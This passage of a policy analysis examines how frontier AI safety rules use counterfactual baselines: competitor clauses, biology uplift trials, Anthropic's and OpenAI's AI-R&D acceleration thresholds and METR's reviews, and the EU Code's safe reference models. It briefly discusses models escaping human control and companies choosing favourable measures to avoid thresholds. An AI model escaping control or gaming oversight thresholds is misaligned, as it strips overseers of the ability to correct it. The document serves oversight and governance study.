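| Google DeepMind, for adjusting security | Publicly available models with weaker security | Yes |
| Microsoft | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | Yes |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Yes |
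| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other leading models | Yes |
| SB 53 | Public information from sources other than AI models | Yes, but other AI models don't count |

OpenAI appears twice because it uses one baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and another to decide how strong its safeguards must be. A model could be judged dangerous by comparison with 2021 and still get weaker safeguards because of what a rival had released.

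Alaga and Chen reviewed such policies in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used. Alaga and Chen distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. They recommend that companies say which they mean, which would take almost no effort. Otherwise, an outsider can't tell whether "low marginal risk" means that a model is harmless or that its rivals are equally dangerous.

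Even a clearly stated moving baseline can mislead. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes the heaviest testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. This saves effort where an open model adds little. But a model well below the best can still be dangerous, as with the EU's moving baseline, and the developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it once people have downloaded it. According to the paper, most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools, so developers often lack the evidence the scheme requires.

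### Why a company would compare itself with its rivals

Suppose anyone can download a model that has no safeguards and helps with a dangerous task. A company sells an equally capable model with a filter that blocks the same help but also mistakenly blocks some legitimate questions from biologists. An attacker will use the free model, so the filter hinders biologists and prevents almost no harm.

Anthropic argues more broadly that if one developer stops to add protections while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. The world could then end up less safe than if the careful developer had continued. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

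A baseline fixed in the past also becomes less relevant over time. The Frontier Model Forum points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment became much cheaper, for example, a comparison with 2021 could attribute some of the danger from that change to the model. The forum also doubts that companies could keep to a fixed standard without an industry-wide or international agreement.

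OpenAI's competitor clause lets it relax its safeguards only if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. Relaxing them must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

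The requirement to stay more protective prevents two companies from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, if both follow the clause and judge each other correctly. Suppose company A's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and company B's block 95%. A could drop to 96%, but B could not then follow, because A would still be stricter. However, a third company that blocks only 50% would let both of them drop to just above 50%. Mistakes could also lead both companies to lower their safeguards. If A wrongly believed that B blocked only 80%, it could drop to 81%, and B could then drop to 82%.

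### Three judgements about a competitor

Williams and colleagues break a claim of this kind into three judgements. The company has to establish that:

1. the competitor's model has crossed the capability threshold;
2. the competitor lacks equivalent safeguards;
3. weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

Companies struggle to make even the first judgement about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. A competitor's model is easier to test if its weights are public. Otherwise a company may have to rely on what the competitor publishes, which can be incomplete or exaggerated.

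Safeguards are harder to see from outside. A competitor may keep some of them secret, and different methods can give equal protection. A company that underestimates its competitor's safeguards could weaken its own for no good reason, and competition gives it a motive to underestimate them.

The third judgement depends on how the harm would happen. For deliberate misuse, the attacker has to know about the more dangerous model and be able to switch to it. Someone who uses a popular chatbot might not know that a little-known open-weight model would help more, or might not be able to run it. Using both models together must also give the attacker no advantage, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely because models have different strengths.

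They think the total risk of accidents would probably rise. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more people to it. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models will escape is nearly 2%. The companies' argument is therefore strongest for attackers who can easily get the other model, and much weaker for other dangers.

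*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the whole approach. It compares AI developers with laboratories that study dangerous viruses, using a hypothetical laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Most people would not excuse that laboratory on the grounds that others were equally careless. Williams and colleagues note that biosecurity experts do sometimes treat the added risk as low if several laboratories already work with the same virus, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

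A commenter on the post argued that there are only three to ten leading developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be a third to a tenth of the total. That is roughly right when the risks are small. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 3%, and removing one developer lowers it by about a third. But if each has an 80% chance, the total is 99.2%, and removing one still leaves 96%. Each developer could then claim a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points while having an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself.

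Some courts have faced this problem in asbestos cases. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

Anthropic has removed the clause that Williams and colleagues quoted, which let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Since a rewrite in February 2026, its policy has separated the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals and has a model capable enough to automate AI research, it commits to delaying that model until there is a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If rivals also have such models and can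 all make a strong safety case, Anthropic commits to matching their safety, with delays if necessary. If even one of those rivals can't make a strong safety case, neither commitment applies, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

The new policy makes such reasoning easier to see. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. If it relies heavily on that argument, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the decision. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small.

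### How small increases add up

Suppose a rule forbids any release that raises the risk of some harm by more than 5%, and developers measure the increase from the previous release. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 4%, all ten pass, but the final risk is 1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48 times the original.

| Release | Increase since the previous release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
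| 2 | 4% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 4% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 4% | 48% |

If the rule measured risk against a fixed baseline, the second release would break the limit. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual increase in risk "risk creep", and Alaga and Chen warn that every model can look safe while the cumulative danger becomes unacceptable. The UNFCCC's draft standard for carbon projects gets stricter with time because it makes most baselines fall every year, whereas a rule with a moving AI baseline becomes more lenient for the next developer after each dangerous release.

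A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. The second release breaks the limit even though it adds no more risk than the first. After the tenth release, even an exact copy of an existing model would be 48% above the baseline, and its developer would need strong safeguards that might prevent very little. The competitor clauses address this situation.

A fixed baseline can also miss part of the total risk if developers apply it to one model at a time. Suppose ten companies release equally capable models, each of which would add 4% to the risk in a world without the other nine. All ten pass a 5% limit however old the baseline is, but together they may add far more than 5%, especially if the harm grows with the number of users. Someone would have to estimate the combined risk to notice the excess. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable,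 which requires an absolute limit as well as a comparison.

### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with an AI model than with a stated alternative. To measure it, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, set both the same tasks and give only one group the model. The other, the control group, stands in for the world without the model. If the groups are large enough, differences in skill should roughly balance out. Researchers measuring uplift can create their own comparison group, while those studying forest credits have to search for comparable forests.

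*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet. A group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters turned off, and the researchers blocked AI models for the other 76. Nobody gave the participants instructions or told them which materials to use.

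The main test was whether participants could complete all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five in the control group (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial was unlikely to detect anything but a very large effect. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group, although chance could explain this difference too. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

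Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). A company could cite this as evidence of no clear uplift, while a regulator could object that the chance of success may have more than doubled. OpenAI's threshold doesn't specify how much assistance is "meaningful", so the trial can't settle who is right. OpenAI has sometimes avoided the problem by being cautious. According to Anterola and colleagues, it treated GPT-5 as having reached the High threshold without definitive evidence that it had.

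Written and computer-based tasks gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with scientific training and programming experience mostly did one task each. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had also been tested on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

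The two results are compatible, because explaining how to grow cells is different from keeping them alive. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Part of the uplift may depend on skill at using AI, since in the second study the models alone often outscored the novices using them. Both trials used 2025 models, which are well behind those of late 2026, so neither result shows how much a current model would help.

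A company also has to convert success at a task into a risk of harm. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues calculate the harm with and without AI by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, then take the difference. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and calculate that public access to the most advanced models could add about $68 billion. That figure is proportional to the starting estimate, so the interval alone gives a range of $14 billion to $136 billion. Many of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, and the calculation ignores how AI helps defenders. For biological attacks, the researchers found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold.

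### Finding people without AI

A control group is useful only if its members don't use AI. Suppose 60% of people succeed with a model and 40% without it, a true uplift of 20 percentage points. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the group given the model, 45% of the control group will succeed, and the measured uplift will fall to 15 points. If half do, it will fall to 10. Cheating in the control group makes a model look less dangerous than it is.

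Hong and colleagues largely avoided this by supplying the laptops and blocking AI on them and on the network. Four of the 76 control participants admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that some participants had used AI elsewhere, though most of those doing the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, who had little reason to cheat.

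The control participants in that study also had to use the "Web" tab in Google, because an ordinary search could show an AI-written summary above the results. "Internet only" would have described what most people did a few years earlier, but researchers now have to impose it, and they can't easily remove pages that someone else wrote with AI. Keeping AI out more thoroughly also makes the control group less like the people who might misuse a model in real life.

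The right control group depends on the rule. To apply a baseline of current tools, researchers should let the control group search normally, including reading AI summaries. The measured uplift may then shrink as search engines improve, even if the model under test stays the same. To apply OpenAI's 2021 baseline, researchers have to keep the group from using AI, but the group would still have videos and articles published after 2021. For Anthropic's example of 2023, they could give the group models from that year, if the developers have kept them running.

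Researchers could also keep the results from a carefully run control group and compare later models with them. They would not have to recruit new people to work without AI each time, and an auditor could check the old records. But the later participants would have to be similar to the earlier ones, and students who have learned biology with an AI tutor may perform differently even when they work without it.

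## AI rules that refer to the pace of progress without AI

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a threshold for AI models that speed up AI research. If research moved much faster, new dangers could appear before anyone had prepared for them. To apply either threshold, the company has to compare its recent progress with the progress it would have made without AI's help. An uplift trial can observe work without AI by having volunteers go without it for a summer, but no leading AI company will stop using AI for a year to make this comparison.

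### Anthropic's doubling test

Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, models can cross the threshold in two ways. They could become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Otherwise, there has to be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two parts:

- **The pace.** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect, and also at double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant AI contributions. A sustained rate is one that lasted for at least three model generations.
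- **The cause.** It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or higher general productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company in a normal year triples both its compute and the efficiency of its methods, which together are worth a 9-fold increase in scale. Yearly increases multiply, so at double the rate the company would achieve an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase in one year, rather than 18-fold.

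| Growth in compute | Gain in efficiency | Combined increase | Rate compared with a normal year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| 9× | 3× | 27× | 1.5 |
| 27× | 3× | 81× | 2 |
| 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

In the third row, a bigger computing budget explains the whole doubling, so the company would not have crossed the threshold. In the last row, compute grows as usual, and efficiency has to improve at three times its old rate.

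Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in training methods is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45.

Doubling the labour alone speeds up this progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5, because the extra researchers have to share the same computers.

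The first part of the test combines a projection with a past record. Progress must be double both, so the higher of the two is the effective baseline. A high baseline makes the threshold harder to cross, just as it helps the owner of a cement kiln avoid a permit. Anthropic has less freedom than the kiln's owner to choose which past years to use, but it must decide when AI's contributions became significant.

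That date could matter a lot. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Suppose an index rose by 10 points a year before April 2024, 19 points a year afterwards and 36 points a year now. The current pace is 1.9 times the baseline if 2024 and 2025 count as years without significant AI contributions, and 3.6 times if they don't.

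### OpenAI's one-fifth test

OpenAI's 2025 framework defines a "Critical" level of self-improvement. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by causing a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace that can be sustained for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. This fivefold pace is far beyond Anthropic's doubling. With Anthropic's figure of 9× for a normal year, it would mean an increase of about 59,000-fold (9^5) in a year.

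OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks. That implies a baseline of 20 weeks, which is close to the 19 weeks between the full release of o1 on 5 December 2024 and the release of o3 on 16 April 2025. However, most of those weeks were in 2025. OpenAI had also released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and announced o3 that December. The gap is 14 weeks from preview to announcement and 31 weeks from preview to release, so a fifth of the time could be from about three weeks to about six. OpenAI could settle this by writing "20 weeks" into the rule, although it would still have to define a generation.

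### Seven times faster on one measure

In November 2026, OpenAI published data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The data seem to show OpenAI's progress speeding up more than fivefold. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results for models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested all the models on the same sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Because this is more than five times as fast and the faster trend has lasted for several months, OpenAI might have to stop developing new models on a literal reading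 of the rule.

But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise solving problems. Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Loss therefore misses most of the progress that produced o3, the model OpenAI used in its example of a generation.

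This also makes the baseline very low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Even ordinary progress looks like a huge acceleration when the baseline is near zero.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the model it released in about March 2026 combined two years of research. This is consistent with the total fall in loss since GPT-3.5, about 0.19, which steady progress of a little under 0.05 a year would also have produced. If the research advanced steadily but its results arrived late, the graph would show a sharp bend without any acceleration. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but it is a plausible explanation that doesn't require AI to have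 sped up the research.

The bend could also come partly from the measurement. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and its figures may not correct for a change in how its models split text into pieces. He doubts that this explains the whole pattern. Two broader capability indices do not show the same break. METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

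Whether progress sped up in the past also depends on the measure used. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on a fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A company that wanted to avoid crossing a threshold could choose the measure on which it had improved least. A rule can prevent this by naming the measure in advance, but developers might then focus on whatever it doesn't cover. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

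### How the companies judged themselves

Anthropic has reported on its own threshold twice in 2026. In its review of the February case, METR (2026) noted that it relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, and the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself.

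In its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to SiliconANGLE, it added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But in the private version, Anthropic also called it plausible that the company exceeded a factor of two overall. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

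METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called the company's early warning threshold.

METR also spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic's pace of progress, without payment from the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

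| Method | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence METR saw | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

The policy does not specify whose models to count or what to do when the estimate is this uncertain. The UN's draft standard for carbon projects resolves such doubt against the developer by using the cautious end of the 95% interval. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would use 2.8 and conclude that progress had more than doubled. If Anthropic instead had to show with 95% confidence that progress had doubled, it would not yet have crossed the threshold.

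*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment alongside the policy and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

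If Anthropic concludes that its models have crossed the threshold, it must get an outside review of any risk report that it has heavily redacted. Anthropic therefore decides when outsiders must check its work. The trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review, but Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR review the report anyway, but a rule shouldn't depend on a company's willingness to be reviewed.

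A model reaches OpenAI's lower self-improvement threshold, "High", if it helps researchers as much, compared with 2024, as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached even that level. More recently, OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested that AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027, according to Lorica, but this forecast does not show whether OpenAI's current models have reached either threshold.

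### A second counterfactual

Even if everyone agreed that Anthropic's progress had doubled, they would still have to work out why. This requires a second counterfactual, namely how fast Anthropic would have progressed in 2026 with its actual staff and computers but without AI's help.

METR estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On that estimate, a pace that rose from 1 to 1.9 would have risen to only about 1.2 without AI. METR called the estimate subjective. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

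*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, proposes a different cause. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI coding agents because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in late 2025, and the cause may have been the same as OpenAI's.

If so, Anthropic's recent pace would itself be progress without significant AI contributions. Once it had lasted for three model generations, it could become the new baseline, as the fastest such rate on record, and Anthropic would then have to double its pace again to cross the threshold. This explanation fits the timing of the change in pace well. It is harder to tell whether it fits the later data, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

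Another difficulty, according to Tadepalli, is that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a reason to buy more compute for their experiments (not the training compute that METR ruled out). He estimates that counting that compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to below 50%.

Greenblatt's formula shows why the share is hard to determine. If AI triples the effective amount of research labour and the company also triples its compute for experiments, progress in training methods becomes three times as fast.

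| Comparison | Progress without AI | Progress with AI | AI's share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add AI but keep the old compute | 1 | 1.83 | 41% |
| Remove AI but keep the new compute | 1.64 | 3 | 68% |
| Remove AI and the compute bought because of it | 1 | 3 | 100% |

All three comparisons use the same facts but differ in what they remove from the hypothetical world besides AI. Evaluators of forest credits can similarly disagree about whether to remove one project or the whole credit market.

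Anthropic's policy partly avoids this problem because its test is only whether automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Even 41% would probably be enough. OpenAI's wording is stricter because the model must be "causing" the generational improvement, and the framework doesn't explain how to divide credit among the model, the staff and a larger budget.

### Records to keep now

Nobody can rerun 2023 to find out how fast a company would progress without AI. Forest researchers can at least look for similar forests without a project, but every leading AI company now uses AI in its research. Companies can still keep records that would narrow later disputes:

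| Record | What an auditor could check later |
|---|---|
| Old models and a fixed set of private tests | Whether a change in the trend comes from the models or from the way the company tested them |
| The dates when each model finished training and most staff could use it | How long a generation took, including models the company never released |
| Monthly compute, split between training, experiments and AI agents doing research | How much of the acceleration a bigger budget could explain |
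| Staff numbers by type of work | How much hiring could explain |
| Who or what proposed, coded and ran each experiment | How much of the research AI did |
| A dated forecast of the coming year's progress | Whether the "expected" rate came before the results |

The forecast would take almost no effort. Without one, a company could decide what it had expected after seeing how fast it had progressed. It could file the forecast and the measure it intended to use with an outside body each January.

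Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development, mainly to detect security threats and misbehaviour by people or models. The company could also use these logs to help estimate how much of the work AI did. They would be more useful alongside small experiments in which the company randomly assigned some projects to teams using only its 2025 models, or no models. These experiments would measure how much AI helps with a project, not how much it speeds up the whole company, but they would provide better evidence than asking staff. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR gave those answers little weight.

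Outsiders can also keep their own records. METR's *Notes* include an analysis that separates the contributions of humans and AI agents to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Progress on a small model may not match progress on the largest ones, but no AI company can redact the results.

For records inside a company, secrecy is the main obstacle. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment by arguing that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That argument gets weaker as methods become outdated. A company could give the full records to an outside custodian now and agree to publish them after two or three years, when they would be less useful to competitors but could still show whether the company's earlier judgements were right.

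## Comparing with a model that exists: the EU's safe reference model

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer compare a new model with an older one that is already on the market. An inspector can give both models the same test, which is impossible with the imaginary 2024 model in SB 1047 or with a year of research without AI. The comparison determines how much outside scrutiny the new model gets.

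The Code dates from 10 July 2025. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can show that they comply with the AI Act by following it. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and says that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

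The safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risk under the AI Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed that its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. Most of those would be well behind the leading models. Appendix 2 of the chapter offers their developers a lighter procedure if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model.

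### Which models can serve as the reference

A model can be a safe reference for one type of risk but not another. Every developer has to assess at least four types of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

To qualify, the reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have completed the Code's full risk assessment. In the second case, its developer must have found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so "safe" means safe by the developer's standard.

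A model released in June 2025 can therefore qualify without any assessment under the Code, and this allowance has no expiry date. The Code's drafters had a practical reason for it, since otherwise nobody would have had a reference model at the start. But it also lets some of the least examined models serve as references. The US Congress made a similar exception for existing factories in 1977.

The developer also needs enough visibility into the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes the developer has this visibility for its own models, and for another company's model if it has everything it would need to assess that model fully, including the weights. This requirement rules out most competitors' closed models and prevents the guesswork about rivals' safeguards that weakens some company policies. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to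 think the reference model's risk is unacceptable.

### One model and three conditions

Suppose a company released model A after a full assessment that included outside evaluators. It has now trained model B, which is smaller and cheaper to run. To treat B as similarly safe with regard to some risk, the company has to meet three conditions:

1. It does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for B to cause that kind of harm.
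2. B scores no higher than A on suitable "light-weight" benchmarks, both for general ability and for abilities relevant to the risk.
3. It knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

The table gives invented scores out of 100.

| What the benchmark measures | A | B | Is B's score low enough? |
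|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 80 | 74 | Yes |
| Knowledge useful for biological and chemical weapons | 62 | 55 | Yes |
| Working without supervision | 30 | 24 | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | 48 | 53 | No |
| Manipulation | 40 | 40 | Depends on the margin |

The Code lets B's score exceed A's by a "negligible margin of error", and the company may disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially increase the risk. But the company must also add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors and missing information, which makes the comparison stricter. The Code gives no number for either margin.

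Suppose each benchmark has 400 questions. A score of 62% then has a standard error of

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 400) ≈ 2.4 points,

and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.4 points if their errors are independent. To be 95% confident that B is no better than A, the company would need B to score about 5.6 points lower, or roughly 56. A company that used the same uncertainty in its own favour would accept a score of 67. With a benchmark ten times as long, the 5.6 points would shrink to 1.8, so longer tests would settle many disputes about the margin.

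Under the cautious margin, B's equal score for manipulation isn't low enough. B can therefore count as similarly safe for weapons and loss of control, but not for cyberattacks or manipulation.

The other two conditions could still change that. Suppose the company connects B, but not A, to software that operates laboratory equipment. B's score for weapons knowledge would still be 55, but someone without laboratory skills might now be able to use that knowledge, so B would fail the first condition. SB 1047's performance test used only benchmarks and would have missed this. But repeating a benchmark is much easier for an inspector than checking what a company could reasonably have foreseen.

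### What the developer saves

If B qualifies for a risk, the company doesn't have to get independent outside evaluators to test B for that risk before release, or give them free access to B afterwards. If B qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the updates it would otherwise send the AI Office every six months on its most capable models. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on a similarly safe model. It still has to assess B itself and explain to the AI Office how A and B meet the criteria.

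Losing outside testing matters because, for a model like B, outside evaluators would be the only people besides the developer to test the comparison before release. It may matter less than it seems, though, because outside testing is often weak. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators typically get limited access, information and time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that they may avoid unwelcome findings because they depend on the developer for access to future models, much as carbon auditors depend on their clients. The Code includes measures to improve outside testing, such as suggesting at least 20 business days for most evaluations. But it also lets a developer go without outside evaluators if a proper search finds none who are qualified.

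By early December 2026, no developer seems to have said publicly that it had released a model under Appendix 2. Companies have had wording to adapt since August 2025, when METR (2025) included a section on similarly safe models in an example safety framework. The leading companies have little use for the provision when they release their best models, because a model that beats all its predecessors fails the benchmark condition. The provision is more useful for cheaper models like B. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has used it, since a developer that did wouldn't have to publish a summary. When the Code came out, CSET criticised it for this limited disclosure.

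### Whether B can be the next reference

Suppose the company next trains model C, which is slightly more capable than B, and wants to use B as the reference. B came out after the Code, so it qualifies only if it has gone through the full risk assessment.

The company could argue that it has fully assessed B. The full assessment consists of identifying the risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable and adding safeguards if they aren't. B went through all of this. The Code excuses similarly safe models from outside evaluation, so B has completed everything required of it. A model whose developer could find no qualified evaluators would presumably count as fully assessed, even though it too had no outside testing.

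A later paragraph in Appendix 2 supports the opposite reading. If A loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another reference for B or bring B under all the Code's requirements. The second option includes completing the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. This wording implies that outside evaluation is part of the full assessment and that B has not completed it. On this reading, B could serve as a reference only after outside evaluators had tested it.

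The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a different part of the Code by its ordinary meaning, surrounding text and purpose, and the same method can help choose between these readings. In Appendix 2, the ordinary meaning of "completed" does not settle the question, but the surrounding text supports stopping the chain. The purpose does too, because the recitals require the Code to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The chain therefore probably stops at B, though the Commission could remove the doubt with one sentence of guidance.

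If it does stop, the company must compare C directly with A and measure any "minor increase" from A's score. If it doesn't, small increases could add up from model to model, as they do under a moving baseline, and no outsider would have tested the models in between.

The six months also matter more in a long chain. If A proved dangerous, the company might not start reassessing C until B had lost its status, which could add another six months. That is longer than OpenAI took to get from o1 to o3. The Code limits this delay to some extent, because a company with good reason to think that a model's risk is no longer acceptable must update its assessment within a reasonable time, whatever the reference model's status.

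### A chain of 95 devices

US law has allowed such chains for medical devices since 1976. A manufacturer can sell many devices without a clinical trial if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market (the predicate). The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the difference raises no new kinds of safety question. A device cleared this way can then be the predicate for another.

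In "The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip" (2013), Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the predicates of the ASR XL, a hip implant made by DePuy, and found 95 devices going back more than five decades. DePuy had not tested the implant in a clinical trial before selling it. The company recalled it in 2010, after British data showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years.

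Each comparison may have looked reasonable when the FDA accepted it, even though the last device was very different from the first. The case shows that a chain of comparisons can bring a new design to patients without anyone testing it on people. The researchers chose an implant that had failed, so we can't infer from it how often such chains cause harm.

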